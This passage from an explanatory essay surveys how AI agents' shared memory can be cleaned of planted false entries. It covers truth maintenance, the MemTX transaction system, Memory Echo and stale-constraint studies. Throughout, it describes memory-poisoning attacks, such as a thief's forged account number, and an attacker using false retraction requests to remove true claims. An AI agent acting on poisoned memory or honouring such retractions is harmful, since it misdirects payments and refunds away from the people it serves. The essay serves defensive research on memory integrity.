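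Records of where each memory came from make false entries easier to find. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test that planted 30 false entries of five kinds in a memory and compared seven ways of cleaning it up. The score measured how well each method removed the false entries, kept the useful ones and prevented the false ones from returning. Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both scored 0. Deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, at 0.64, while filters that inspected the text scored 0.036. But if email counts as an untrusted source, deleting by source would also remove the details of every honest supplier who had sent them that way.

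A more precise method is to record which messages each summary came from. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes regenerating a summary from the remaining messages when somebody deletes one of its sources. This keeps the rest of the summary's contents.

Most of this research concerns privacy, where the aim is to erase the text. An agent that withdraws a false claim should instead keep a record of it, marked as false and excluded from ordinary searches. Lin and colleagues warn that contamination can return after an apparent cleanup through summaries, search indexes or copies. If the agent had no record of rejecting an account number, for example, it would treat the number as new information when it reappeared.

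### Beliefs that fall with their reasons

Jon Doyle's *truth maintenance system*, from 1979, addressed this problem by storing the reasons for each belief. Whenever a program draws a conclusion, it records in the system which premises it used. In the simplest case, a belief is "in" if all the premises of at least one of its reasons are in, and "out" otherwise. When a premise goes out, the system rechecks everything that depended on it.

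Suppose the invoice agent has two reasons to believe that the new account belongs to the supplier: the web page and a phone call. From this belief, it has concluded that the next payment should go there. If the page turns out to be a forgery, the call still supports the belief, so the belief stays in. If the accountant then realizes that she called a number listed on the same page, the belief goes out, and so does the conclusion about the payment. "Out" means that the agent has no remaining reason to believe the claim, not that it believes the claim is false.

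The system must also stop a belief and its own copy from supporting each other, by requiring every chain of reasons to end in something outside that loop. Otherwise, a number that the agent had copied into the company's register could remain a trusted belief after both the page and the call were discredited.

Doyle's system keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that instead labels each belief with sets of assumptions, any one of which would be enough to support it. The supplier's new number would have two such sets, one containing "the page is genuine" and the other "the call reached the supplier". The agent can store the old and new numbers together, each under its own assumptions, without deciding between them.

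The system also records *nogoods*, which are combinations of assumptions that lead to a contradiction, and avoids them from then on. This helps keep a withdrawn claim from returning, because once the agent has ruled out "the page is genuine", nothing it later derives from that page alone can become trusted.

In logic, giving up a belief is called *contraction*. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, explain that the remaining beliefs must no longer imply the one the agent gives up, and that the agent should lose as little else as possible. For example, suppose the agent deletes the false account number but still believes that the supplier uses its parent company's account and that the parent's account has that number. It would then derive the number again, so it has to give up one of these two beliefs as well. Logic alone doesn't settle which, though source grades could. Standard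 AGM theory has no place for such grades, because it treats basic and derived beliefs alike and doesn't record where they came from.

Truth maintenance requires the program to report its premises. A conventional program can do this exactly, but a language model that writes a summary doesn't produce a reliable list of what influenced the summary.

### How MemTX handles a refund

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, apply these ideas to the memory that several agents share. MemTX is software that sits between the agents and their memory. It borrows the *transaction* from databases, a group of reads and writes that the system checks before making the changes final. Each record is in one of eight states:

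| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Raw | An agent has recorded an observation |
| Tentative | The record is a draft inside a transaction |
| Validated | The record is between draft and commitment |
| Committed | The record has passed all the checks |
| Action-safe | The record was committed in a transaction meant to have outside effects |
| Quarantined | The record failed a check or lost its support, but may return |
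| Superseded | A newer value has replaced the record |
| Revoked | The record is permanently withdrawn |

In the paper's example, a customer-support agent looks up order 841, and the tool reports that the order qualifies for a refund. The agent opens a transaction, MemTX takes a snapshot of the memory, and the agent saves the claim as tentative. When the agent asks to commit the claim, MemTX applies four checks in order:

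1. The agent's confidence in the claim must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority of at least 0.9.
2. The current time must fall within the period for which the claim is valid.
3. The claim must survive a comparison with other values for the same fact. If another agent committed a different value after the snapshot, MemTX rejects the claim as stale. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to a person.
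4. None of the records from which the agent derived the claim may be awaiting withdrawal.

Refunds are irreversible, so they must also pass a gate, which blocks them while any tentative record from outside the snapshot, including the agent's own, is undecided. The agent therefore has to commit or cancel its claim about order 841 before it can issue the refund. In transactions meant to have outside effects, the snapshot must also contain at least one action-safe record.

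Suppose the lookup tool was wrong and somebody revokes the claim. MemTX follows the recorded links to everything derived from the claim. It revokes derived beliefs, and it quarantines summaries, customer profiles and shared copies until the agent can rebuild them from other sources. It logs reversible actions as needing to be undone. If the refund has already gone out, MemTX can only log it as irreversible, and the company has to ask the customer for the money back.

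The gate has a weakness, because an action-safe record about something unrelated would satisfy its last condition. Louck's rule is better for a payment because it checks the specific account number. MemTX's repair is also cruder than de Kleer's system, because it revokes every derived belief, even one that another source still supports. The agent then has to resubmit such a belief as a new record.

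### Results on 90 ordinary and 56 harder cases

Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight rivals on 90 cases. Sixty were traps, such as a faulty tool result or an old value that arrives after its correction, and 30 were legitimate tasks that a system should allow. Another 56 cases, 40 of them traps, combined several problems. The table gives the percentage of cases handled correctly by MemTX and by whichever rival did best.

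| Model | MemTX, 90 cases | Best rival | MemTX, 56 cases | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6 | 82.2 | 87.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1 | 67.8 | 51.8 | 44.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4 | 83.3 | 89.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2 | 81.1 | 91.1 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 92.9 | 76.8 |

On GPT-5.5, the strongest of the five models, MemTX was statistically tied with a version of another system, Cordon, that used MemTX's method of withdrawing derived records. The tie did not hold on the harder cases or in 24 simulated refund tasks. The Cordon version completed half of the refund tasks and made a harmful refund in a quarter, while MemTX completed all 24 without harm. MemTX also caused no harm with the other four models.

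The size of MemTX's lead is partly due to the test design. The researchers built each group of harder cases around one component of MemTX, so a rival without that component was likely to fail the whole group. The main results also don't test the gate's requirement for an action-safe record, because no transaction in those runs used the strictest setting. When the researchers applied that setting to every transaction, MemTX lost 13 to 17 of the 56 harder cases if the memory had no action-safe records yet, and at most two if the memory was full of them.

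The researchers also checked 5.5 million possible states of a small version of the system and found no violation of its safety conditions. While preparing this check, they found and fixed a bug that had left some derived records in place after a cancelled transaction. As with Louck's proof, the guarantee covers only the links recorded in the system.

### Undeclared copies and second attempts

MemTX failed badly on two groups of the harder cases. In one, an agent copies private information into a shared summary and then acts on the summary. MemTX can block this if the agent declares where the information came from, but agents often copied the text without declaring its source. Every system failed all of these cases with every model. Labels that survive rewriting would address this, but only if the program attaches them without relying on the agent.

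The other group involves retries. Suppose an agent submits an old value after another agent has committed a correction to it. MemTX rejects the old value because the correction arrived after the first agent's snapshot. If that agent retries in a new transaction, the new snapshot already includes the correction, so the old value no longer counts as late. MemTX then compares only the authority of the two sources and can accept the old value. With three of the five models, every system failed to keep the old value out, though MemTX succeeded every time with GPT-5.5.

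Retrying after an error message is normal behavior for an agent, so a memory system has to expect it. One remedy, which Li and colleagues did not test, would be to store each rejected value with its source and original date, much as de Kleer's system stores nogoods. The system would then reject a second attempt from the same source unless the agent added new evidence.

### One source that looks like seven

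Using an erroneous claim also makes it harder to withdraw. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *Memory Echo* for a process in which an agent retrieves a claim, writes a new note based on it, and later retrieves both. After six rounds, the memory contains seven records from one source. An agent that counted them as seven independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise the probability that the supplier's number is correct from 0.3 to over 0.999.

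The researchers tested this with 190 questions and four memory systems, including Mem0 and LangMem. They first planted a wrong answer to each question. In one condition, the agent stored the answer once. In the second, it also retrieved the answer six times, and in the third, it wrote a new note after each retrieval. The agent then received the same verified correction in all three conditions.

Retrieval alone did no harm. Agents in the first two conditions answered 98.4% of the questions correctly after the correction. Agents that had written notes answered only 64% to 68% correctly and gave the old wrong answer 20% to 23% of the time. The correction was in their memory, but seven other records there contradicted it.

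The problem persisted when the researchers ran 30 more searches without writing anything. They measured the share of the results taken up by the old claim and its copies, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to higher positions. In three of the systems, the share was 0.66 on the first search and 0.65 on the thirtieth. The fourth was slightly worse. Waiting therefore doesn't help, and a single correction doesn't help either unless the agent also deals with the copies.

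The proposed remedy, FPA, leaves the old records in storage but controls which ones reach the model. It allows one record per original source, excludes records that a verified correction has replaced, and instructs the model to prefer verified information. A final step can replace the model's draft with a short passage from the verified source. With FPA, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% for Kimi K2.6. The starting figures are higher than 64% to 68%, apparently because they also include agents that had only retrieved the claim.

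The researchers added the parts separately for DeepSeek:

| Parts in use | Correct answers, % | Old wrong answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 10.6 |
| One record per source | 65.1 | 9.5 |
| Exclude replaced records | 82.0 | 1.0 |
| Both of these | 63.7 | 1.2 |
| Both, plus verified information | 91.2 | 3.1 |
| All of these, plus the last step | 92.0 | 2.8 |

Excluding the old claim nearly eliminated the old wrong answer but didn't supply the right one. Similarly, if the agent withdraws the thief's account number, it still needs an account to pay, so someone has to restore the supplier's previous number or get the current one from the supplier.

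When the correction was missing or unreliable, FPA cut accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. It also cut accuracy on travel planning from 78.5% to 69.0%, because the older records there were useful rather than misleading. In the benchmark, FPA received information about which records shared a source, which a real agent would have to track itself. The planted answers were also artificial, such as "Pomodoro technique" in reply to a question about whether someone is religious, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is.

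### Expiry and a limited budget for checking

Some errors need no thief and no faulty tool, because a true claim simply goes out of date. The agent can give each claim an expiry date and return it to quarantine when that date passes. Let p be the probability that a claim was right when somebody last confirmed it, and c the rate at which such facts change. The probability that it is still right after a time t is:

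p × exp(−ct)

If a supplier changes its bank once every ten years on average, c is 0.1 per year. The probability that its account number is correct then falls from 0.99 to 0.95 in about five months. A company with 200 suppliers would have to make about 485 calls a year to keep every number above 0.95. Checking every five months is probably too cautious, because a bank will often return money sent to a closed account, so an outdated number costs the company less than a thief's. The company can also make fewer calls by checking a number only when a payment is due.

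An agent that can't recheck everything has to choose what to recheck, and Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, found that agents choose badly. Each agent inherited six short memories and could look up the source records of two before making a business decision. According to one memory, a discount had driven customers away and the company must not use it again. A later record withdrew this finding, and an agent that looked up the memory's source would see the withdrawal.

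Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI checked that memory in only about one episode in five. When the test removed the warning and the ban from the memory, they checked it in about two thirds of episodes. They seemed to treat a firmly stated rule as settled. As a result, 77% of decisions in the main run followed the outdated rule. The models readily accepted the correction once they saw it. All 32 agents that looked up the record themselves made the decision it supported, compared with 2 of the 118 that did not.

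Nakayashiki then used one of the two lookups to show the agent the crucial record. This raised the number of decisions that agreed with the current record from 34 to 145 out of 150, without a larger budget. Results were similar for ten other models. This isn't a practical remedy, because it requires knowing in advance which memory is out of date.

Agents also checked the crucial memory more often when they had more lookups: in 5% of episodes with one, 17% with two, 42% with three and 89% with four. Choosing at random would have given 17%, 33%, 50% and 67%, so the agents did worse than chance until they had four lookups, enough to check most of their memories.

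Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory made no measurable difference. Adding a one-sentence instruction to prefer checking memories that state a limit on one of the available actions raised correct decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. The test suited this rule well because the outdated memory banned the most tempting action. An outdated permission could be more dangerous, and the rule would not lead an agent to check it. For the invoice agent, a better rule might be to check whichever claim would do the most harm if wrong, which before a payment is the account number.

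### Withdrawing a claim that was true

An attacker can also use retraction to remove a true claim. Suppose a phone call has raised the probability that an account number is correct to 0.97. If a message then arrives that is twice as likely when the number is wrong as when it is correct, the probability falls to about 0.94, below the 0.95 required for a payment. A strict threshold keeps false claims out, but it also lets fairly weak evidence suspend a true one.

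A thief might begin with an email telling the company to stop using the supplier's old account number. If the agent deletes that number, the thief's number may look like the first one on file. The agent can safely pause payments on weak evidence, because a pause is easy to reverse. It should require much stronger evidence to remove the old number, and doubts about that number should not make the new one more credible.

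MemTX gives agents a tool for revoking committed records, and revocation is permanent. A misled agent could revoke a true belief along with everything derived from it. The MemTX tests cover six kinds of error, but false requests to revoke are not among them. A request to revoke should have to pass the same source checks as a request to promote.

Language models can also withdraw too much without an attacker. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. All the models chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the priority. When the same candidate also had the highest score, and the answer should have stayed the same, the models were right only 46.7% of the time. When the answer should have changed, they were right 93.1% of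 the time.

The models often dropped the conclusion along with the reason. Asking them to reason briefly first raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%, while telling them to review the remaining evidence helped much less. Most of these are small models from last year or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But an agent can use ordinary code instead of a language model to determine which reasons remain. If the code stores the web page and the phone call as separate reasons for the supplier's number, it can discard the page and keep the number.
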